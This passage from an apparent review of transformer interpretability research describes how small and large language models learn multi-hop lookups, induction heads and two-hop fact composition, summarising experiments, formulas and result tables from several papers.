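and the right answer is C. Every prompt pairs the tokens differently, so memorising pairs does not help. The transformer has three layers with one attention head each and a vocabulary of 30 tokens. Guo and colleagues trained all its weights together with Adam for 10,000 steps, using 512 new prompts per step.

Progress was slow for about 400 steps. The loss then dropped abruptly around step 800, and accuracy became nearly perfect. In the slow phase, the model learned to answer with the end of a randomly chosen chain. With five chains, this answer is right one time in five and gives a loss of log 5 (1.61), compared with log 30 (3.40) for guessing among all 30 tokens.

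To make even this guess, the model had to distinguish bridges from ends, which both appear as the second token of a premise. It used the fact that only a bridge also appears as the first token of another premise. At step 400, each position in the first layer attended about equally to all earlier positions. In the second layer, the position of every second token attended equally to the first tokens before it and copied them. In the third layer, the last position attended equally to all the second-token positions and summed their contents. Each second token raised its own output score, while each copy of a first token lowered that token's score.

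If every appearance counts equally, the scores in the example are:

| Token | As second token | As first token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D (sources) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B, E (bridges) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C, F (ends) | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The bridges cancel out and the two ends tie for the highest score. In the real model the cancellation can only be approximate, because more positions can copy a first token that comes early in the prompt. The guess does not depend on the A at the end of the prompt, so the model does not have to match any tokens. This may be why it learns this method first.

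### Looking up the bridge, then the end

By step 10,000, the model made one lookup per layer. These are the steps that lead to the answer in the example, with copies written as A′, B′ and B″:

| Layer | Position | Attends to | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (B) | 3 (A) | A′ |
| 1 | 6 (C) | 5 (B) | B′ |
| 2 | 9 (last A) | 4, which holds A′ | B″ |
| 3 | 9 (last A) | 6, which holds B′ | C |

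The first two layers form an ordinary induction head, which finds the bridge. The third layer uses the bridge for another lookup of the same kind. The first layer also makes copies for the other chain, but those copies match neither A nor B, so the same weights can handle more chains as long as attention is sharp enough.

### Keeping intermediate results apart

After the second layer, the vector at the last position contains both A and B″. The third layer has to look up B, not A again. In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain how a transformer can do this. They trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on prompts with six pairs of tokens and a starting token, and found the same division of work between the layers.

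In their account, each layer writes its copies into a separate "buffer", because it transforms them with its own value and output matrices. Let M₁ and M₂ be the products of these matrices in the first and second layers. The last position then contains e(A) + M₂e(B), and the position of C contains e(C) + M₁e(B). The score that the third layer gives to C's position includes the term

(M₂e(B))ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (M₁e(B))

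where W_Q and W_K are the third layer's query and key matrices. If M₂ᵀW_QᵀW_KM₁ is close to the identity matrix, this term is large for every token B. In effect, the query reads what the second layer wrote and the key reads what the first layer wrote.

The other contents of the two vectors add noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, with random matrices and embeddings, the noise is of order n/√d for n stored items in d dimensions. Their model has 400 dimensions, so the noise with three items is about 0.15, compared with a signal of 1.

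A matrix close to the identity matches any token with itself, even one that never appeared in training. The trained model answered every question correctly when the prompts contained new pairs of familiar tokens, and more than 82 percent correctly when the bridge was a token it had never seen in training. The measured matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and they moved towards this form as accuracy rose.

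Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the model. They added a fixed random matrix to the matrices one layer writes with and to those the next layer reads with, scaled by a separate trainable strength in each case. This gave the two layers a shared buffer from the start. An unmodified three-layer model could not learn the two-hop task from 30,000 examples, but the modified one generalised much better unless the two strengths started with opposite signs. Adding an identity matrix instead had no effect, although earlier research had found this change useful for single lookups. An identity matrix would leave a copy of A in the same form as an original A, so the model could confuse the two.

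With the random matrices, a standard 12-layer GPT-2 model also needed 75 percent fewer training iterations to learn three-step true-or-false questions from PrOntoQA, a collection of artificial logic problems. These experiments are stronger evidence for the buffer account than the attention patterns alone, because the matrices had the predicted effect on training.

A model that writes out its intermediate steps doesn't need a new buffer for each hop. Once it writes B, B is the last token, and an induction head can look up B's successor as before. Two layers are therefore enough for any number of written hops.

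### When models combine lookups in parallel

Guo and colleagues contrast their trained model with double induction, the parallel method from theory. In the example, the second layer would let C's position use its copy of B to find the earlier B and copy A from there. In the third layer, the last A would match this copy and retrieve C. This works only if A B comes before B C, because C's position cannot attend to later positions.

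Both methods need three layers for two hops, so the trained model could not have used fewer layers by learning the other method. The parallel method needs fewer layers for longer chains, but the experiment provides little evidence about which method training would find for them.

Transformers can learn the parallel method. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on prompts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with questions of 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five layers for eight and six layers for sixteen. A six-layer model that made one hop per layer could make only five hops. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups of the construction. It may have helped that the training included questions of every length up to 16 hops and that the model had to give an answer at every position.

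Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of layers also affects which mechanism a model learns. Their models made one hop per layer when they had more layers than hops. When a four-layer model had to make four hops, it combined several premises at once in its second layer. Training may therefore produce parallel lookups mainly when one hop per layer is not enough, but no experiment described here varied only the depth and compared the resulting mechanisms.

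### Three numbers that reproduce the jump

Guo and colleagues also reduced the final mechanism to three parameters. Their model extends Reddy's model of the induction head by one more lookup. It uses a simplified softmax,

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

which is the attention to one position with score u when M other positions have score zero. The model is then

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N)

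L = −log S(ξw₃, V)

Here 2N is the number of positions in the list of premises, N is the average number of earlier positions a first token competes with, and V is the vocabulary size. The parameter α sets how strongly each second token attends to the first token of its premise, β sets how strongly the last position attends to the bridge, and γ sets how strongly it then attends to the end. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much information gets through at each stage. The constant ξ, which Guo and colleagues fix at 30, converts attention to the end into an output score.

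For five chains, with N = 10, the formulas give:

| α | β | γ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

If any one of the three parts is missing, attention to the right end stays near its starting value. The final softmax makes the change in the loss even sharper. With V = 30, raising w₃ from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the probability of the right answer from 13 to 93 percent.

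Guo and colleagues trained the three parameters with gradient descent, starting from small attention weights. The loss hardly changed for about 1,000 steps, then the loss and all three parameters changed abruptly. This step count can't be compared with the full transformer's 800 steps because the optimiser and step size were different.

The model leaves out the MLPs and treats embeddings as orthogonal. It also fixes the last position's attention scores for all other tokens at zero, so it cannot learn to guess among the ends. Because ξ is constant, the model does not have to learn to turn the retrieved token into an output. Learning this step contributed to the plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiments on induction heads.

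### What the small model says about the cause

Guo and colleagues conclude from this simulation that the guessing mechanism causes the full transformer's slow early progress and the sequence of lookups causes the later jump. Their evidence is that the small model, which has only the lookups, shows the jump without the slow phase.

This comparison gives little support to the first conclusion, because a model that cannot represent the guess could not have shown the improvement that guessing brings. The simulation also cannot show whether the guessing stage delays the lookups, speeds them up or does not affect them.

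The simulation shows that three nested lookups can produce a jump, but not that they caused the one in the transformer, where the embeddings, MLPs and output layer were also changing. That explanation is plausible because the attention weights for the lookups rose at about the same time as the loss fell. A more direct test would fix some of these attention patterns in the full transformer from the start, as Singh and colleagues did for the induction head, and measure how the jump changes.

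The three parameters may also leave out parts that larger transformers use. In the five-layer models described earlier, keeping only the expected two-hop circuit clearly reduced accuracy.

### Longer chains, one head at a time

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied how models learn longer chains. Each prompt contains four chains, and each token is a random vector of four numbers, redrawn for every prompt. The model is trained to output either only the end of each chain or every token on the way as well.

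Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, on each version. When the end was the only target, none of them learned chains of three steps, and all had a final squared error above 0.7. A model that always output the average of the four possible ends would have an error of 0.75, so these models may have been stuck in a guessing stage like the one Guo and colleagues found.

When the intermediate tokens were also targets, the models learned chains of up to five steps if they had enough layers. In every run, they learned the steps in order, which Muşat calls an implicit curriculum. Training on these targets gives the model more help than the mixture of easy and hard questions in the theorems described earlier, because every example contains the correct result of each step.

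Training on final answers alone is sometimes enough, however. The four-layer model of Wang and colleagues learned four hops from training data that gave only the result of the last hop. Muşat's failures therefore do not establish a general limit at three reasoning steps. They may depend on the random token vectors or on the training length of 10,000 steps.

To see how the heads develop, Muşat trained a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on four-step chains, again with the intermediate tokens as targets. The loss fell slowly for more than half of the training. Then an induction head appeared abruptly in layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first token of the chain. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 used that token to retrieve the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later retrieved the third and fourth. Each new head built on the earlier ones, so the model could learn the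 lookups one at a time.

Muşat traced the attention patterns of three 12-layer transformers that had learned three-step chains. Each used a circuit of four heads, although three would have been enough. In each model the first useful head connected the two tokens of every premise, but the arrangement of the other heads differed between models. When Muşat replaced the attention of each head in the circuit with its expected pattern, and that of all other heads with a neutral pattern, the error stayed below 0.05. Removing further connections usually raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89.

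Muşat also proves that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, under assumptions similar to those of Tian and colleagues. Under these assumptions, each layer can at most triple the length of chain that a position holds. Muşat argues that such limits could explain why some abilities appear only in larger models. But the bound allows 13 steps with three layers and more than 265,000 with twelve, so it is unlikely to limit language models on ordinary questions.

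### Tests on language models

Guo and colleagues tested whether language models also guess among the ends. Their main test used Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They wrote two-hop questions about family relations, places, biology and time zones. In a biology question, for example, they gave a species' genus and that genus's family, then asked for the species' family. The model had to answer without writing out any steps first.

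Adding one irrelevant chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer for every kind of question. With more chains, the model gave the right end about the same probability as each wrong one, which is what guessing among the ends would produce.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one irrelevant chain. Afterwards, it gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. They had predicted this because chains that do not match don't affect the lookups. The result is good evidence that the model stopped guessing. However, the other chains wouldn't affect double induction either, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which mechanism the fine-tuned model used.

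With one irrelevant chain in the prompt, three other models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, behaved much like Llama-2-7B. With more irrelevant chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the correct end, while OLMo-7B gave it a lower probability than the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models were close to the jump, but they did not follow these models through training.

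Other tests from 2024 gave conflicting results. Muşat found that large language models could follow chains of up to five equations almost perfectly without writing any steps, even with four chains in the prompt. Wang and colleagues asked each of three models the same four-step question nine times. GPT-4o answered correctly twice, GPT-4 once and Claude 3 Opus never, although all three could solve such questions when they wrote out the steps.

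The order of the premises may explain part of this difference. In Muşat's example, the prompt defines every variable before using it in another equation, so a model can work out each value as it reads and may need only one more lookup at the end. The question from Wang and colleagues listed its premises in mixed order. It was also only one question, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how these models perform in general.

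Newer tests suggest that answering without written steps is still difficult. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reported results for five pretrained language models from several developers, with reasoning turned off. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. At the largest input size, 128, no model reached the required 90 percent accuracy, corrected for chance, on lookups of one, two or three hops. Since the models failed even with one hop, the test does not show whether combining two hops adds difficulty.

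Allen-Zhu separated the two more clearly in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026. The prompts state some people's birth years directly and give others only by saying that one person was born in the same year as another. For example, if the prompt states that Ann was born in the same year as Bob and that Bob was born in 1972, the model has to find Bob before it can give Ann's birth year.

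All the models answered at least 99.1 percent of the one-hop questions correctly when the prompt contained no background text. On two-hop questions, most scored close to random guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, the largest tested, reached about 50 percent accuracy. Changing the wording, the answer format or the subject of the questions made little difference. Allen-Zhu notes that larger models with more training data may do better.

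These models have far more layers than two hops require, and Guo and colleagues' three-layer transformer learned a similar task in about 800 steps. So the obstacle is more likely that ordinary training text rarely forces a model to combine two lookups before it writes the next word. Llama-2-7B's rapid improvement after fine-tuning also supports this explanation.

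## Controlled experiments on two-hop reasoning from memory

When both facts are in the prompt, any layer can look them up. Facts learned in training are harder to combine because each is stored in the weights of particular layers. Suppose a model has learned that Eve's mother is Ruth and that Ruth was born in Oslo. When asked where Eve's mother was born, it has to answer "Oslo" without first writing "Ruth".

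### Why a fact may need two copies

Most experiments use questions in the format "Eve, mother, birthplace". At the position of "mother", the early layers can recall that Eve's mother is Ruth, and the later layers then have to recall where Ruth was born. But the model learned Ruth's birthplace from examples such as "Ruth, birthplace", in which Ruth's token embedding enters at the bottom of the network. If only the early layers store the birthplace, the model cannot use it here, because those layers have already run by the time it recalls Ruth. The later layers need their own copy of the fact, which they must be able to retrieve using the internal vector for Ruth that the early layers produce.

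Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, calculate how much storage different ways of answering need. With 1,000 people and 17 relations between them, each fact takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits:

| How the model answers | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 170,000 |
| Two copies, one for each hop | 340,000 |
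| A separate answer for every two-hop question | 2.9 million |

A transformer runs each layer only once per token, so the researchers expected it to need two copies of the facts. If the model writes the intermediate name, "Ruth", before it answers, the name enters at the first layer, so one copy is enough.

To test this, Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four other properties, such as a birth city. The training data stated every fact in a one-hop question and contained ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. From the final loss, they estimated how many bits a model must have stored under each way of answering. They compared these estimates with the limit of 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li had measured.

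Without written steps, the results fitted the two-copy explanation far better than the alternatives. The estimate rose almost to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as the models came close to learning everything. With written steps, the models learned more than they could have at their size if they had stored two copies, and the estimate approached the limit for one copy.

This evidence is indirect because it depends on the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 in their own one-hop experiments. Counting one copy instead of two would roughly halve the two-hop estimate, to about 1 bit per parameter. The measured 1.6 lies between the two estimates, but closer to the one for two copies.

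They also tested the models on two-hop questions containing parts that had been held out of the two-hop training data. Without written steps, the models could answer a new question if both of its facts had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions, but failed if either fact had appeared only in one-hop questions. With written steps, the models always succeeded when the second fact had appeared only in one-hop questions, but never when the first person had been held out. Results for other held-out parts varied between runs. A model that needs only one copy of a fact may therefore still be unable to use it everywhere.

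Johnston and colleagues found no support for two copies when they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal vectors, to identify the bridge. In the largest model they probed, the probe's loss at the relation's position in the last layer was 3.81 for the bridge and 3.82 for any other person related to the first one, compared with 6.47 for an uninformed guess. The bridge was also no easier to read in models that generalised than in models that had memorised their answers. Two copies remain possible, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

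The memorising models came from a version with only four relations. With R relations, there are R times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions, so if training uses ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, each two-hop question appears 10/R times as often as each one-hop question. That is about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations and 2.5 times as often with four. With four relations, the models memorised two-hop answers one by one until they ran out of capacity, and hardly learned the single facts. Learning those facts would have let them combine facts and reach a lower loss, but they would first have had to lose some of the answers they had already memorised.

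### Sudden generalisation, with exceptions

Many of these experiments build on *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, which Boshi Wang and colleagues published in 2024. They trained transformers on single facts and on two-hop questions that combined some of them. Long after the models had learned the training questions perfectly, they began to answer new two-hop questions too, a delayed generalisation called grokking. But they did not learn to answer two-hop questions about facts that they had seen only on their own.

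Venuto and Venuto (2026) report in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that the 2024 study found the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers use it to retrieve the answer. The study therefore showed that a transformer can learn to combine stored facts without writing out intermediate steps. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that the study traced the model's failure on the other facts to the second hop needing its own copy of each fact. A version of the model whose two halves shared weights could combine those facts too.

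In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this failure separately for each hop. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. About 95 percent of the facts, here called practised facts, also appear in two-hop training questions. The other 5 percent are isolated facts, which appear only on their own. The researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions made only from practised facts.

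The model soon learned the training questions. It then reached perfect accuracy on new combinations of two practised facts, and later learned to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. Even after 3.5 million training steps, it almost never correctly answered questions whose second fact was isolated.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Model that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
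| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The last column shows results for a modified model described below. An appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for this model, about 80 and 60 percent, in the two cases that start from an isolated fact.

This asymmetry fits the idea of two copies. Learning a fact on its own puts it in the lower layers, which is enough for the first hop but not for the second. The two studies disagree about first facts learned on their own, which Johnston and colleagues' models could not use. Those models were small and close to their storage limit, whereas an eight-layer model of this width has about 57 million weights in its layers. The extra capacity may help, but neither study tested this.

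### Where the bridge appears

To find the bridge, Zhang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its intermediate vectors, a method called the logit lens. By layer 5 of 8, the vector at the position of "mother" strongly predicted Ruth. After that layer, the probability of Oslo began to rise at the position of "birthplace".

They then replaced the layer-5 vector for Ruth with one from another fact that also leads to Ruth, such as "Adam, sister". Early in training, this usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Later, replacements from practised facts began to work, at about the time the model learned to combine two practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work when it learned to answer questions whose first hop was an isolated fact. The first hop therefore generalises once every fact that leads to Ruth produces nearly the same internal vector, whether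 or not that fact appeared in a two-hop question.

The second hop fails because of what the upper layers learn from single facts. In "Ruth, birthplace", the lower layers have already found Oslo, so the upper layers only have to turn the internal vector for Oslo into an output. A single matrix predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly on one-hop questions like this, but did much worse on two-hop questions. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the last relation to the token before it in layers 6 to 8, answers to one-hop questions hardly changed, while accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

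The strongest evidence came when Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers directly, feeding the isolated facts into layer 6 as internal vectors without adding any new two-hop questions. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially. The model had already stored these facts, but its upper layers could not use them before this training.

### Running the same layers twice

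A model can pass through the same weights twice instead of storing two copies. In Zhang and colleagues' modified model, the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so both hops can use one stored copy. This raised accuracy on questions with two isolated facts from almost zero to the figure in the table. On questions from Wikidata, a database of real facts, the corresponding GPT-style model reached 66 percent.

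Sharing weights also made the internal vector for the bridge more similar to an ordinary token's input embedding. The cosine similarity between them rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means the vectors are perpendicular and 1 means they point the same way.

This method seems to need many two-hop examples. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact. Zhang and Chen used only two or four, and their looped model never answered more than 1.2 percent of questions about isolated facts correctly. The two studies differ in other ways, so we can't infer an exact threshold from them.

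Zhang and Chen then changed how the bridge reaches the second pass. Their model converts its first-pass prediction back into a token embedding and puts it in a separate slot, which the answer position can read during the second pass. In six runs, average accuracy on isolated facts reached 99 percent and stayed there. When the slot held the model's internal vector, accuracy was at most 3 percent, although the first pass still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9 percent of these questions. At least in this design, the second hop needs the bridge in the right form as well as the right weights.

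Those runs and Johnston and colleagues' experiments trained the model only on the answers, but language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained the same model that way, average two-hop accuracy on isolated facts peaked at 78 percent and then fell to 49 percent. The model still recalled every single fact and usually found the bridge, so it was losing the second hop. In a version with idealised targets for the other words, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 percent if training used only the answer in two-hop sentences. It is unknown how training on the other words damages the second hop, but experiments that train only on answers may overestimate how well ordinary language models retain the skill.

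### The identity bridge

The same problem can arise without any two-hop training questions. If a model learns only "Eve, mother → Ruth" and "Ruth, birthplace → Oslo", the data gives it no evidence that Ruth as an answer and Ruth as an input are the same person. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) therefore add an example like "Ruth → Ruth" for every bridge, and call these examples the identity bridge.

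Their proof uses a model that adds the embeddings of all tokens in the question and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, so each answer's score is the sum of the individual tokens' contributions. They call this model an embedding-MLP, though it has no nonlinear step and corresponds to one transformer layer with uniform attention. The theorems cover the case with one relation for each hop, where each starting person (such as Eve) leads to a different intermediate entity (such as Ruth) and a different answer (such as Oslo).

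Without the identity bridge, the two relations in the two-hop question contribute equally to the scores for Ruth and Oslo. The answer therefore depends on Eve's own contribution, which is larger for Ruth. Lin and colleagues prove that the model gets every two-hop question wrong.

With the identity bridge, the optimal solution has these properties, in units where training requires the right answer to lead by at least 1:

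- "Ruth" alone favours Ruth over Oslo by at least 1.
- "Ruth, birthplace" favours Oslo over Ruth by at least 1, so adding "birthplace" moves the scores by at least 2 towards Oslo.
- "Eve, mother" favours Ruth over Oslo by exactly 1.
- "Eve, mother, birthplace" therefore favours Oslo over Ruth by at least 1.

The model must also score Oslo above other cities. This follows from the preference for a small nuclear norm that Huang and colleagues used to explain why a model may infer that Raul speaks French. The token "Ruth" now supports both Ruth and Oslo as answers, while "Eve" supports Ruth. The norm is lower if the two tokens have similar scores, so "Eve" comes to support Oslo as well.

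The positive theorem requires many entities and an assumption that fixes the form of the solution. It also describes the solution with the smallest norm but does not prove that training always reaches it. But in tests with one first-hop relation, GPT-2-style models and three newer designs answered almost all unseen two-hop questions correctly.

Accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations increased to nine. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, restored much of the lost accuracy. They also made the internal vector for "Eve, mother" more similar to the one for "Ruth".

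*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for a one-layer model with trainable attention. Training updates the attention and value matrices first, then the output layer. With identity bridges, the value matrix gives Eve and Ruth nearly the same vector, because both have Ruth as an answer. Whatever the output layer then learns about Ruth also applies to Eve. Without identity bridges, the two vectors stay nearly perpendicular and the model does no better than chance. In the paper's experiments, GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way scored 99.7 percent with the bridges and 0 percent without them.

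However, the test prompt leaves out the first relation. The prompt is equivalent to "Eve, birthplace", and Oslo counts as correct, although Oslo is where Eve's mother was born. Xu and colleagues describe this as reasoning by analogy, in which a property passes between entities with similar vectors. Their theorem therefore proves that a direct link forms between Eve and Oslo, which a model that combined the two facts would not need.

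### Reasoning or shortcut

Lin and colleagues also call their own model's solution a shortcut, because it only adds scores and never finds Ruth first and then looks up her birthplace. Such a link would be expected to become less accurate as relations are added. With nine first-hop relations, Eve has nine possible two-hop answers, and a link from Eve alone cannot show which one is correct. GPT-2's accuracy fell as the simplified model's did, which suggests that it used a similar shortcut. Pretrained language models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on single facts also showed signs of a shortcut. When they learned to answer a two-hop question correctly, the probability they gave that answer also rose on prompts that omitted the first relation.

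Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of real composition. Their model still answered correctly when they replaced its vector for Ruth with one from an unrelated fact about Ruth, but it became less accurate when they added noise to that vector. If the model had linked Eve directly to Oslo, its answer would not have depended on the vector. In the layer-by-layer predictions from early in training, the probability of the final answer rose before the bridge had clearly formed, as it would in a model that had memorised whole questions. After grokking, the bridge formed before the probability of the final answer rose.

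The two results are compatible because the training data differ. Lin and colleagues' data contain no two-hop questions and only one second-hop relation, so a shortcut is often enough. In Zhang and colleagues' data, each entity has 20 relations that can be chained in many combinations, and the model is trained to combine them.

Venuto and Venuto tested both kinds of training in a world with 200 entities and 20 relations. Identity bridges without two-hop questions gave zero accuracy on all two-hop questions. In another change to the data, they included two-hop questions made from practised facts and repeated each single fact with a placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Ruth, birthplace", so that "birthplace" stood where the second relation stands in a two-hop question. An ordinary eight-layer model then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly.

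The new format worked only if practised facts also appeared in it, and it failed completely without two-hop training questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that practised facts connect the new format to the second hop, so the model treats isolated facts the same way. But the placeholder changes only a fact's position in the prompt, and the fact still enters at the bottom of the network. Since they did not examine the trained model's layers, it is unclear whether the change gave the upper layers a second copy of each fact or taught the model to answer in some other way.

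## Observations of large pretrained language models

Researchers study models trained on ordinary text to see whether the patterns from the theorems and small experiments also occur at scale. They often compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, to see when a skill or a circuit appears. But many things change between two checkpoints, so two changes that coincide may have a common cause. To find out whether one caused the other, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing attention heads or altering the training data.

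### A jump in the first few billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15, so the model typically gave the 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, a probability ratio of 1.5, and then hardly changed. The final value was similar in models of very different sizes.

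Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump where the loss briefly fell more steeply. In the large models, this happened 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

Changes in individual predictions were also consistent with copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance in the text. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

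Olsson and colleagues caution that their timing is imprecise because they had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model. They also caution that during this window the models may have learned to combine attention layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. A constant score does not prove that the mechanism stays the same, because predictions of the 50th token also improve during training.

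### What removing heads shows

Two of their experiments changed the models directly. The first let each attention head mix the previous token's key into the current token's key, which gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models did so earlier than they had without it. The change made less difference in larger models.

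Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but their exact share is harder to determine because MLPs may process what the heads retrieve. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning rests on the heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and on the models' resemblance to smaller ones.

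Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. In a list where each line's label depended on its pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, another head placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern. Induction heads can therefore do more than copy, but a few examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from them.

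Later removal tests gave mixed results. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences when their induction heads were removed, while a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from small open models impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect.

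The results also depend on what counts as in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with "function-vector heads", which help a model recognise from a few examples which task to perform. Removing induction heads did more damage to the measure based on early and late tokens, while removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning a task from examples. The jump that Olsson and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence about learning a task from examples, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

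Models can also copy by means other than induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, although they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. A removal test shows which parts a trained model depends on, but a differently built model may not need those parts.

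### An equation for when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) show in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the start of this jump depends on how training divides the text as well as on how much text the model has processed, so it can come at different token counts in different training runs. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context length C (the number of tokens per sequence). They also analysed six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

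For each model, they tracked how strongly its best head attended to the token that an induction head should copy. They took the point where this score began to rise sharply as the start of the induction head. Across 35 models, the number of updates before this point was approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Each update processes B·C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

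Larger batches and longer contexts therefore mean fewer updates but more tokens. For the Pythia models, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the equation gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the combinations three times each, which gives an idea of how accurate the equation is:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, measured | Updates, equation | Tokens, measured |
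|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The equation's predictions are roughly the right size over a wide range, but the benefit of more tokens per update shrinks sooner than it predicts. Going from 64 to 256 tokens of context cut the number of updates by two thirds, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only about a tenth. Extrapolating to the much larger batches and contexts of current language models is therefore risky.

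Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed, but the fit is uncertain enough that a model ten times larger could need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. All the models above 350 million parameters came from the Pythia family and used the same batch size and context length, so this result is less well tested for large models.

Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With a context length of 1,024 and a fixed amount of text, induction heads formed earlier as the batch size grew, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Larger batches leave fewer updates for learning everything else.

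### How often pairs of tokens must repeat

Induction heads are useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition by its frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and its reliability, the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

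To vary the two numbers separately, they generated text from the bigram statistics of web pages and trained 60 small models on different combinations. Induction heads formed when the reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

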